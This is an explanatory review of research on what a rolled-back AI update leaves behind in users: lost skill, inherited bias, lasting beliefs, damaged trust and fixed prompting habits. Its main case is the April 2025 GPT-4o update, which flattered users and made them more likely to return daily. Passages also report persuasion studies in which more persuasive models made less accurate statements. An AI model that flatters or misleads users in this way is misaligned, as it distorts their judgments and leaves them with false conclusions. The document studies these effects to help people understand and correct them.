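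The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with the AI could reach that threshold by copying its answers. As a result, 185 of the 191 people in the AI group stayed in the analysis, compared with 120 of the 163 in the control group. The people left in the control group were probably better at fractions to begin with.

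In the replication, the researchers tested everyone before the AI appeared and used that test to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions the participants had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so the sudden change on the screen could not alone explain a gap between the groups. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or about a fifth of a problem per person over the three problems. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

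The evidence that AI use makes people give up is therefore mixed. Skipping did differ significantly in the reading experiment, but that analysis included only 168 people, and the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. It is fairly clear that people did slightly worse on their own just after using the AI, but less clear that they had become less willing to try.

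How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the replication, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and these people later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who reported not using it at all solved 89%. They had no more help than the control group, so they were probably more able or more motivated in some way that the three easy pretest problems did not detect. A similar difference may partly explain the poor results of those who asked for answers.

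Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which brief use could reduce persistence. People who have been getting answers in seconds may find unaided work slow by comparison, and people who haven't struggled with a problem may not find out that they could have solved it. Participants took the test immediately after losing the AI, so the researchers can't tell whether the effect would have lasted hours or days. They cite a 2025 randomized trial by Barcaui as evidence that undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework retained less of the material over a longer period.

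A larger experiment in schools, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), gave nearly a thousand high school students access to tutors based on GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had additional instructions to protect learning. According to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*, those instructions told GPT Tutor to help students find an answer instead of giving it away. The article also reports that the students were in grades 9 to 11 in Turkey and that a third group had no AI tutor. The experiment covered about 15% of the curriculum in each grade, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

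During practice, students with GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than students without a tutor, and students with GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the tutors away, the students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than students who had never had a tutor. These percentages are relative, so if the students without a tutor averaged 60 points, those who had used GPT Base would have averaged about 50. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

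For rollbacks, the comparison between the two tutors is more informative than the comparison with no tutor. Both tutors used GPT-4 but had different instructions, which a developer can change overnight. Students who practiced with GPT Base came away with less skill than those who practiced with GPT Tutor. If a school had used GPT Base for one unit and then switched to GPT Tutor, the switch would have improved the next unit but would not have made up for the practice students missed in the first.

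Experienced professionals may lose skill too, although the evidence is observational. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four clinics in Poland that introduced an AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

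The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result, but other changes might. The patients examined after the AI was introduced were slightly younger and included more men. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the association, but the study had no comparison clinic that went without the AI over the same months. In reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had also nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. The larger figure includes the 734 performed with the AI. Doctors with that much more work might have found fewer adenomas even without the AI.

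It is also unclear how serious the missed growths were, since the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed. The study doesn't measure what happens after an AI is withdrawn permanently, because the doctors were still using it on other days. If they had lost some skill, they might have regained it after weeks of working without the AI.

### Beliefs measured weeks later

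Researchers have followed beliefs for longer than errors or skills. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory, while others discussed an unrelated subject with it. The conversations about the theory reduced participants' belief in it by about 20% on average, and the reduction was no smaller two months later.

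Political persuasion seems to fade more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom and 19 language models on hundreds of political issues. Among participants contacted again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the effect was declining exponentially towards zero, which a single follow-up can't confirm, its time constant would be about 29 to 35 days, somewhat shorter than the 46 days estimated above for phone habits.

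The difference may be because the model in the conspiracy experiment answered each person's own evidence. Someone who has heard a convincing reply to their main reason for a belief may have little cause to return to that belief. On a political issue, people are likely to encounter the opposing arguments again within a few weeks. Either way, a change in belief from a conversation of a few minutes can last a month or more, much longer than it takes a developer to restore an old model.

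In both studies, the researchers told the models to persuade people. A faulty chatbot usually has no such instruction, and a flattering one tends to support what the user already thinks. The model in the conspiracy study also moved people towards the truth, and a false belief might fade sooner if everyday experience contradicts it. However, persuasiveness does not depend on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

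Participants in these studies were not told that the AI had been wrong. Psychologists who study corrections have found that people can go on using information in their reasoning after learning that it was false, which is called the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert named the effect in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Their participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still referred to the paint or the gas when answering questions about the fire, such as why there had been so much smoke.

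The usual explanation is that the false detail has become part of a coherent account, and removing it leaves a gap. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied on the paint and gas less when the correction gave them another cause, such as evidence of arson. *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, by Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang (2010), tested warnings given beforehand. A detailed explanation of the effect made people less likely to use the retracted information. A general reminder that published facts are not always checked helped less. Combining the detailed warning with an alternative explanation worked better than the warning alone, but did not eliminate the effect.

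A rollback is a weaker correction than any of these. The participants in the warehouse experiment learned exactly which statement was false. When OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o, it explained publicly that the update had been too agreeable, but it did not tell individual users which of their conversations had been affected. Suppose the withdrawn version told someone that their novel was ready for publishers. To correct that belief, the person would have to hear about the fault, connect it with that conversation, and find another way to judge the manuscript. If they ask the restored version about something else, they may never hear about the fault.

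### When another version takes the AI's place

Most of these experiments compare people who have lost an AI with people who never had one. After a rollback, the users exposed to the faulty behavior still have a chatbot, and the comparison group has been using one all along without that behavior.

Suppose two groups of students use a chatbot for their fractions homework, and one group gets a faulty version for five days. Both groups miss some practice, so the fault's lasting effect on skill comes only from the extra practice the first group missed, which could be none. The 6-point gap in the replication by Liu and colleagues therefore does not measure what a rollback leaves behind. A fault would reduce skill only if it led people to use the chatbot more, or to ask it for answers more often, than the normal version would have. GPT Base and GPT Tutor show that two versions can differ in this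 way. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o could have had such an effect, since the people who tried it in OpenAI's test were more likely to come back daily.

Inherited errors are more directly relevant to rollbacks, because a sound version would not have taught them. Another experiment by Glickman and Sharot comes closest to testing whether using the sound version afterwards gets rid of these errors. In each trial, the 120 participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was moving to the right, then saw an algorithm's answer. They worked with three algorithms in turn, for 30 trials each. The accurate algorithm was always right, the biased one overestimated by 25 points on average, and the noisy one made errors about as large but in both directions.

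Before any advice, people's estimates were 0.6 points too high on average. This rose to 2.7 points while they worked with the biased algorithm. With the accurate and noisy algorithms, it was 1.3 and 1.2 points, neither significantly different from the starting level. The bias appears to have largely disappeared when another algorithm took over.

The order of the algorithms makes this less certain. Glickman and Sharot used three orders, and none took people straight from the biased algorithm to the accurate one, as a successful rollback would. About two thirds of people went straight from the biased algorithm to the noisy one, and the rest used the noisy one first. If the people coming from the biased algorithm accounted for all of the extra error in the noisy stage, they would have kept about 0.8 points of a 2-point effect. The published averages are also compatible with no lasting effect.

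Before each stage, the researchers also told participants that they would work with a different algorithm, and each algorithm had its own letter and color. In a rollback, the product usually keeps its name, and some users don't know that anything has changed, so they have less reason to discard what they learned from the faulty version.

A restored version might correct users as well as stop misleading them. In the dots experiment, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 when they worked with the accurate algorithm, even though they gave their own estimates before seeing its answers. They saw the right answer to the same kind of question every few seconds. A chatbot user is corrected this way only if they ask about the same subject again and believe the new answer over the old one. That may happen often for a programmer who asks about the same library every day, but it is much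 less likely for someone who asked once whether to leave a job.

The laboratory studies could also understate the effects of a real fault, because the exposure is so short. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, an AI tended to judge groups of faces as sadder than they were. Over six blocks of trials, the share of groups that participants judged more sad than happy rose from 51% to 61%. Someone who talks to a faulty chatbot for several hours over five days has more time to learn from it than almost anyone in these experiments.

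Asking users whether a fault affected them is unlikely to show whether it did. In the dots experiment, participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was about equal. A developer who surveyed users after a rollback would probably undercount those who had picked up the model's errors.

Researchers could test a rollback directly by adding a stage to the tissue task. One group would work with the biased adviser and then with a corrected one under the same name. A second group would have the corrected adviser throughout, and a third would have the biased adviser and then none. Everyone would classify images alone at the end, and again a week later. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of the bias that remained after the rollback, and the difference between the first and third would show whether the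 corrected adviser had helped people unlearn it. In their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute paid online participants about £1.30 for a session of about 14 minutes. At that rate, paying 300 people for two sessions would cost less than £800.

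## Research on trust after an automated system has failed and been fixed

A corrected AI can help only people who are willing to follow its advice. Someone who learned nothing false from a faulty AI may still rely too much or too little on its replacement. Engineers and psychologists have studied this problem for decades in factories, ships and cars, often by putting a fault into a simulated machine, removing it and recording how operators responded.

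### When trust matches the system

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, and it doesn't always follow trust. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. After a repair, a survey of trust and a count of how often people use the system could therefore produce different results.

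*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (neglecting automation that would help). Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their potential benefits.

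Even trust that is right on average can respond too weakly or too slowly. If a model's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% and a user's trust barely moves, Lee and See would say that trust has poor resolution. Trust with high temporal specificity follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Users need high temporal specificity to keep their trust accurate through a rollback. In April 2025, a ChatGPT user with perfectly calibrated trust would have trusted GPT-4o's praise less on a Friday and more again the following Tuesday. Few people could do that without knowing about both the update and the rollback.

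### How operators lose trust and regain it

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could control parts of it automatically or by hand. Lee and See report that trust fell gradually after a fault and took time to recover once the fault was gone. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a 1992 dissertation with four experiments on such a plant, Lee found that the effects of both temporary and continuing faults were spread over several trials.

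A withdrawn AI update resembles what Lee and See call an acute failure, after which a system returns to its earlier capability. They report that a first-order differential equation can account for how trust changes. A simple version is

dT/dt = (C − T)/τ

T is the person's trust, C is the level at which it would settle given how the system now performs, and τ is the time constant. Trust follows an exponential curve like the ones Google found for ad clicks. Suppose a user's trust was 8 out of 10 before a fault and 5 when the developer repaired it, and that τ is ten uses. The shortfall of 3 points shrinks to 1.1 after ten more uses and 0.4 after twenty. The example counts uses instead of days because people learn about a system mainly by using it. On these figures, someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day regains most of the lost trust in two days, while someone who asks one question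 a week needs nearly five months.

The equation assumes that people keep using the system, and some of Lee and Moray's operators did not. In their experiment, trust did not fully recover when reliability improved. Lee and See suggest that this may be because an operator who runs a pump by hand cannot see how well the automatic controller would run it. Operators who distrust the controller stop using it, so they miss the evidence that could restore their trust. Two people who differ slightly when the fault occurs can end up with one using the system all the time and the other never using it.

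Like the operator at the manual pump, a chatbot user who stops asking for feedback on drafts has little chance to notice that the system has been fixed. A user who keeps asking but checks the answers is more likely to notice. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it, so distrust can lead people to make the observations that correct it, as long as they keep using the system.

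Trust alone does not predict who will stop using an automated system after it fails. Lee's model of operators' choices combined their trust in the automation, their confidence in their own manual control, and their general leaning towards automatic or manual control. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used three automatic controllers. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. After a chatbot fault, an experienced programmer may therefore go back to working alone, while someone asking about an unfamiliar illness may keep using the chatbot as before.

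The kind of fault also matters. A fault in one of the plant's controllers did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. It's hard to say whether chatbot users would limit their distrust to the area where a fault occurred, since a single product answers questions about code, medicine and marriage. Operators lost more trust after a small fault with unpredictable results than after a large but constant error. They could learn to work around the constant error, and people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Steady flattery is a fairly constant error, so a user who recognizes it can learn to ignore the praise, but ignoring it becomes a mistake once the developer removes the flattery.

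### Aversion to algorithms that make mistakes

People can lose trust in an automated system even if it hasn't broken down. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with 206 to 1,036 participants each, in which a statistical model made ordinary forecasting errors. In Study 1, 361 people predicted how successful business students had been from their applications. Some first went through 15 practice cases and saw how accurate the model's forecasts, their own, or both had been. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten cases.

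The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The table shows how confident participants in Study 1 were in the model's forecasts and in their own, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants had seen beforehand | Confidence in the model | Confidence in their own forecasts |
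|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it by about half a point or more. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not significantly change their confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. They were still significantly less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. The pattern was the same in the two studies that used a different task, predicting how states ranked by number of airline passengers, in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

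Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report six experiments in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This seems to contradict Dietvorst and colleagues' findings, but participants in their study who had not seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in themselves. People may start out with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes.

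Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found the same sequence with a different kind of system in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). Students at Cameron University looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions of it unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

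These results are discouraging for a developer who restores an older model, because the older model makes mistakes too. A user who learned to watch for errors during the fault will find some afterwards, and may take them as proof that nothing has changed. But participants in the 2015 studies had to choose one forecaster in advance for up to ten rounds, whereas chatbot users can accept one suggestion and reject the next. That freedom probably helps, since Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

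### Faults at the start and faults later on

Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, ran two experiments to test whether the timing of a large error affects how much people rely on a predictive algorithm. An error soon after people started using the algorithm reduced their reliance substantially and persistently, while an error after long use had a smaller, temporary effect. In an article from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, the researchers add that trust after an early error never fully returned to the level of participants who had seen no error. People who had already had many good results treated the error as a fluke. When users had more control over how to apply the predictions, the timing made no significant difference.

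Lee and See cite a 1998 study by Jean Fox and Deborah Boehm-Davis in which people continued to trust and use automation less if it had started out unreliable, even after it improved. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), He, Bharos and Gadiraju hoped a debugging exercise would help 234 people judge when to rely on an AI, but people relied on it less, possibly because the exercise showed them the AI's weaknesses so early.

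The evidence is mixed. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) gave 208 people algorithmic advice on 14 legal cases, and trust fell significantly after both early and late errors. In some experiments with robots, a failure at the end of a task damaged trust more than one at the beginning. The timing of the measurement may partly explain this. If researchers ask about trust when the task is over, people who saw an early failure have had more time to recover from it than people who saw a late one.

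When a model is rolled back, the lasting effect of early errors on trust matters most for new users. Someone who had used ChatGPT for two years could regard the five days of flattery in April 2025 as an aberration, but a user who opened an account on April 25 had no earlier experience to compare them with.

The study closest to a rollback is *The Impact of Algorithm Dysfunction on Human-algorithm Collaboration* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a field experiment in the logistics industry. When an algorithm that gives workers recommendations temporarily malfunctioned, workers relied on it less and the joint performance of workers and algorithm suffered. The effect did not fully disappear after the algorithm was working normally again. The participants were employees doing their jobs with a system they had used before, so the result is harder to dismiss as a product of the laboratory.

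However, the failure also encouraged workers who had relied heavily on the algorithm to evaluate its recommendations more carefully and improve them. Some of the lost reliance may therefore have been excessive. Lee and See describe a comparable benefit in a flight simulation, where people who took over monitoring the engines for ten minutes were substantially better at noticing later failures of the automatic monitor. Whether a lasting drop in reliance harms users after a rollback depends on how much they relied on the system before.

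### Apologies, explanations and promises

A developer can try to help trust recover faster by talking to users. Much of the research on this concerns robots. In a 2022 review, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert called the literature on trust repair between people and robots fragmented. Their experiment *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023) compared four ways a robot could respond to its repeated mistakes while working with participants. After each mistake, the robot apologized, explained itself, promised to do better or denied responsibility. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects, and denials worked worst. None fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy.

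The timing of a message may matter more than its type. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner had a robot guide people poorly through a simulated building before an emergency. An apology or promise right after the poor guidance did little, but the same message worked when people were deciding whether to follow the robot again. A company blog post announcing a rollback is like the early message, while a short note inside the chatbot when a user next asks for an opinion would be closer to the later one.

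Dzindolet and colleagues found that telling people why an automated aid might err increased their trust in it and reliance on it, even when the aid didn't deserve it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) similarly argue that people trust an algorithm more when they see its errors as opportunities for it to learn. Such a message would be justified if the developer had fixed the fault, but it could raise trust just as much if the developer had not. Restored trust is therefore poor evidence that people trust the system as much as it deserves.

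Flattery may also be harder to apologize for than a wrong forecast. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's performance, on how it works and on why its designers built it. A wrong forecast mostly affects trust in the system's performance. A user who notices flattery may suspect that the company wanted to keep them coming back, which affects trust in its purpose. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues found that an apology repaired trust between people better than a denial when the offense looked like incompetence, but a denial worked better when it looked like dishonesty. A company that has already admitted the flattery can't deny it, so it may have to show that the behavior was an unintended result of training.

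### A driving habit that outlasted the automation

Trust is at least partly a conscious attitude, but people can also adjust to automation without deciding to. *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (2021) cites evidence that drivers keep a shorter distance from the car in front after using adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed and distance automatically.

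Researchers in Aachen and Würzburg measured how long such an effect lasts. In a simulator, 19 people followed a car by hand for 12 km, then spent 33 km (roughly 20 minutes) in an automated convoy only 0.3 seconds behind it, about 8 meters at 100 km/h. They then drove another 12 km by hand. Their average gap when driving by hand was 2.7 seconds (75 meters at that speed) before the convoy and 2.1 seconds (58 meters) after it. The gap returned to its earlier level about 10 km, or about six minutes, after they took back control.

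Another 22 people drove the whole way by hand, and their gap did not shrink, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added this group later and tested it at a different university. After the convoy, drivers also wandered more within their lane, but the all-manual group did too. This change probably came from the length of the drive rather than automation.

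More than half of the drivers called the convoy highly uncomfortable and over 80% described the distance as very close, yet as a group they followed more closely once they were free to choose their own distance. Users who disliked a chatbot's flattery may likewise have grown used to it, so that a fair assessment from the restored version seemed harsh. The drivers readjusted within minutes, perhaps because they could always see the road.

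### What agreement is worth before and after a rollback

The two kinds of miscalibration can come from the same fault. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about 200 ideas, 100 right and 100 wrong. A balanced model agrees with 80 of the right ideas and 40 of the wrong ones. Of the 120 ideas it endorses, 80 are right, so its agreement should raise the user's confidence in an idea from 50% to 67%. A sycophantic version agrees with 95 of the right ideas and 90 of the wrong ones. Only 95 of those 185 are right, so its agreement should raise the user's confidence only from 50% to 51%.

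In general, when right and wrong ideas are equally common,

P(right | model agrees) = a / (a + b)

where a is the share of right ideas the model agrees with and b is the share of wrong ones. The sycophantic version is slightly better at endorsing right ideas. Its agreement is worth less because it endorses nearly all the wrong ones as well.

Suppose a developer releases the sycophantic version and later restores the balanced one. One user never notices the change and keeps treating the model's agreement as worth 67%. Another notices the flattery and correctly concludes that agreement means almost nothing, but doesn't realize when the balanced version returns.

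| | Warranted confidence | User who did not notice | User who learned to discount agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas endorsed during exposure | 51% | 67%, too high | 51%, correct |
| New ideas endorsed after the rollback | 67% | 67%, correct | 51%, too low |
| Old ideas, if never reconsidered | 51% | 67%, still too high | 51%, correct |

The first user's trust becomes accurate again as soon as the developer restores the old version, but the rollback does not correct the conclusions they have already drawn. If they brought all 200 ideas to the sycophantic version, they now believe in 90 wrong ones that it endorsed, compared with 40 if they had used the balanced model. The second user drew sound conclusions during the exposure but will undervalue good advice from then on. Many people would fall between these two. Someone who noticed the flattery on the third day, for example, could keep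 some inflated conclusions from the first two days and also distrust the restored model.

Suppose acting on a right idea gains a user $100 and acting on a wrong one loses $150, so acting pays on average only when the user is more than 60% confident that the idea is right. For each idea the model endorses, a user who acts on the sycophantic version's agreement loses about $22 on average, while one who ignores the balanced model's agreement misses out on about $17.

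The second user could discover the rollback by checking how endorsed ideas turn out, but they would need roughly 60 outcomes to become 95% sure, assuming they start with no opinion about which version is running and know the figures above for both. Counting disagreements would take only about seven replies on average, because the balanced model agrees with 60% of all the ideas and the sycophantic version with 92.5%. A user who has been discounting praise should therefore take criticism as a sign that praise is informative again, but a user who has stopped asking for opinions won't see any criticism.

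### Failures people see and failures they enjoy

The experiments on automation mostly concern the second user's situation. Operators of the pasteurization plant could see a pump misbehave, and participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' practice rounds learned the true answer after every forecast. People tend to trust a system less once they have seen it fail, and they may still hold back after someone fixes it. A visible failure should therefore lead to disuse that outlasts the fix. People who don't notice a failure have no reason to trust the system less, so they should remain overconfident in whatever they concluded while it lasted. Bias inheritance, in which people carry the same errors into new judgments, can add to this.

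A fault that users like may even increase their trust. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited* (2021), Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin found that people who can't check a model's accuracy judge it partly by whether it agrees with them where they feel confident. By that standard, a sycophantic model would seem very accurate. The user in the example who didn't notice the change might start to treat agreement as worth 80% instead of 67%, and would then trust the restored version too much as well. Or the user might lose trust because of the repair, since the restored version disagrees with 40% of ideas instead of 7.5% and could seem worse.

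The older studies can't show which of these is more likely, because their participants had no reason to welcome a fault. A failing pump made the work harder, and a bad forecast could cost money. Flattery feels like good service, and any harm it does may appear months later or never be traced to the chatbot. The older studies also mainly measured whether trust rose again after a repair. To study a fault that users like, researchers would need to find out whether undue trust falls after the repair and whether users reconsider the conclusions they reached with the faulty version.

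Chatbots are also harder to judge than the machines in most of this research. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe AI's abilities as a jagged frontier, with surprising failures on tasks that people find easy and successes on tasks they find hard. They had 577 people make easier or harder diagrams with a generative AI that had an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. Changing the rate halfway through would test recovery from visible faults. To test a fault that pleases users, researchers could instead vary how often the AI approved of a participant's own wrong diagram.

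It would be hard to correct both errors with a single public notice. A general warning about the chatbot's opinions might lead the first user to reconsider some old conclusions, but it would confirm the second user's distrust. An assurance that the problem is fixed would help the second user, but it might persuade the first that there is nothing left to check. It would be more useful for the developer to give the dates of the fault, ask people to look again at opinions the chatbot gave them between those dates, and explain that its agreement is more reliable now than it was then.

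## Prompting habits and saved context when the model changes

After a rollback, a user can trust the chatbot the right amount and still get worse answers because they keep writing prompts that suited the withdrawn version. Their account may also retain things they wrote during the fault, which the software adds to new conversations. Chat logs and experiments with model updates give some indication of how persistent people's habits are, and several tests from 2025 and 2026 measured how saved context affects a model's answers.

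### How quickly people settle on a way of asking

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyzes 139,535 chat sessions from 7,955 users. The sessions come from WildChat, a collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that users agreed to share. The study uses only the first prompt of each session and separates what the user wanted from how they worded it. In "please write a story about a fox", the story is the request and "please" is part of the wording.

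Over successive sessions, each user's wording grew more like their own recent wording, though different users did not converge on the same style. The trend almost disappeared when Zhu and colleagues shuffled the order of each user's sessions, so it was not just a result of having more sessions to compare. Users kept bringing new kinds of request but rarely tried new wordings. According to curves the researchers fitted to data from 2,032 long-term users, after 20 sessions a user has made about 14 kinds of request in three or four kinds of wording.

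For 13 words and phrases, such as "please", "can you" and "help", the researchers then compared users who had written the term in their first five sessions with users who had not. Depending on the term, the first group used it 5.7 to 49.4 times as often in later sessions. "Please" appeared in 29% of the first group's later sessions and 2.5% of the second group's. For the letter "b", which should reveal little about anyone's habits, the ratio was 2.2.

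People who write "please" early may simply be polite, so Zhu and colleagues fitted a regression meant to separate early habit from personal style:

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁E + β₂k + b

Here p is the probability that a user includes the word in session k, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). E is 1 if the user wrote the word in their first five sessions and 0 otherwise. The term β₂k allows usage to drift over time, and b is a baseline that differs from user to user. β₁ was significant for all 13 words. It should have been close to zero if early use reflected only personal style, because b would have accounted for that style. For "please", β₁ was 4.37, so the odds of using the word were about 79 times as high for an early user as for someone with the same baseline who had not used it early.

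The regression is less conclusive than it looks. E is constant for each person, so the model compares different users, not the same user with and without the early habit. It assumes that users' baselines are unrelated to their early use, but a polite person is likely to write "please" both early and late. β₁ therefore probably includes some of this personal style. Zhu and colleagues say that their data cannot support causal claims. The finding that wording settles is better supported because it compares each user with their own earlier sessions.

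Because prompting habits are this stubborn, someone who had settled on a way of asking before April 2025 probably changed it little during a few days with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and so had little to change back. People who opened an account that week, or who noticed the flattery and deliberately reworded their prompts, are more likely to have kept a new habit after the rollback. That habit may also be confined to one kind of conversation, since users in the study worded requests for social and emotional support more distinctively than any other kind of request.

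### Upgrades people choose and reversals they miss

However, Zhu and colleagues conclude from the same logs that a new model can make people explore different wording again. WildChat began with GPT-3.5 and added GPT-4 in October 2023 through a separate entry point, and 246 users held more than three sessions with each. Most of these users had almost stopped varying their wording by their last few sessions with GPT-3.5. Their first sessions with GPT-4 differed from those last sessions about as much as a new user's early sessions differ from each other.

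That may be right, but the measure compares sessions before the switch with sessions after it, so a user who dropped one fixed wording and immediately adopted another would also score high. There was also no comparison with similar users who stayed on GPT-3.5, and people may have tried GPT-4 because they had a new kind of task.

Even if the finding holds, it is weak evidence about rollbacks. These 246 people chose a model with a different name that they had reason to think was better, so they had a motive to experiment. In a rollback, the developer changes the model, and users may not notice. Since GPT-3.5 remained available, researchers could still use the WildChat logs to check whether people who went back to it resumed their old wording.

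People are bad at noticing such changes unaided. Mohanty, Lim and Luther asked 252 people to use facial recognition to identify soldiers in Civil War photographs (*What Lies Beneath?*, 2023). Each person did eight searches, and the software randomly used either a 2017 model or a 2021 model for each one. In the researchers' own check, the older model returned about 378 possible matches per photograph and the newer one about 20.

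After each search from the second onward, participants judged whether the model had changed since the last one. They were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When the model had changed, 57% thought it had, compared with 62% when it had not. Most searches used a new photograph, which made the comparison harder, but chatbot users face a similar difficulty because they rarely ask the same question twice.

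Participants still responded to the newer model's output. They scrolled through about 12 fewer results per search and rated the model as more accurate. They found 62.6% of the correct matches, compared with 56.1% with the older model, but were no more precise. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to what they did. A rollback may therefore quickly reverse behavior that responds directly to the output, such as how long someone reads, but users may keep a workaround until they decide to drop it.

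Telling people about a change doesn't ensure they understand it. In a two-week diary study, Mohanty and colleagues told 10 regular users of a photo-identification site that a new model was available and let them switch between it and the old one. Participants preferred the new model for 54 of 100 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. They also made up explanations that contradicted each other. One thought the new model read the writing on photographs, and two found the old model slower although both took the same time. Users may make similar guesses about a restored chatbot if the announcement doesn't say what changed.

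### When a better model makes a team worse

Besides learning how to word prompts, users learn which answers they can accept without checking, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing.

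Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted everything would break even. Workers could do better by learning where it failed, for example on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, some workers received an update that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the update made only some of the old errors, such as those on small blue squares, and the workers' earnings improved. For another group, the update made errors on objects that Marvin had judged correctly before. These workers did worse than people who had kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn again when to distrust it.

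Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the earlier version got right)

A score of 1 means the update makes no new errors. Ordinary retraining can fall far short of that. When the researchers trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital on 5,000 cases instead of 200, it became more accurate overall, but its compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning it mispredicted 60% of the cases that the first model had predicted correctly.

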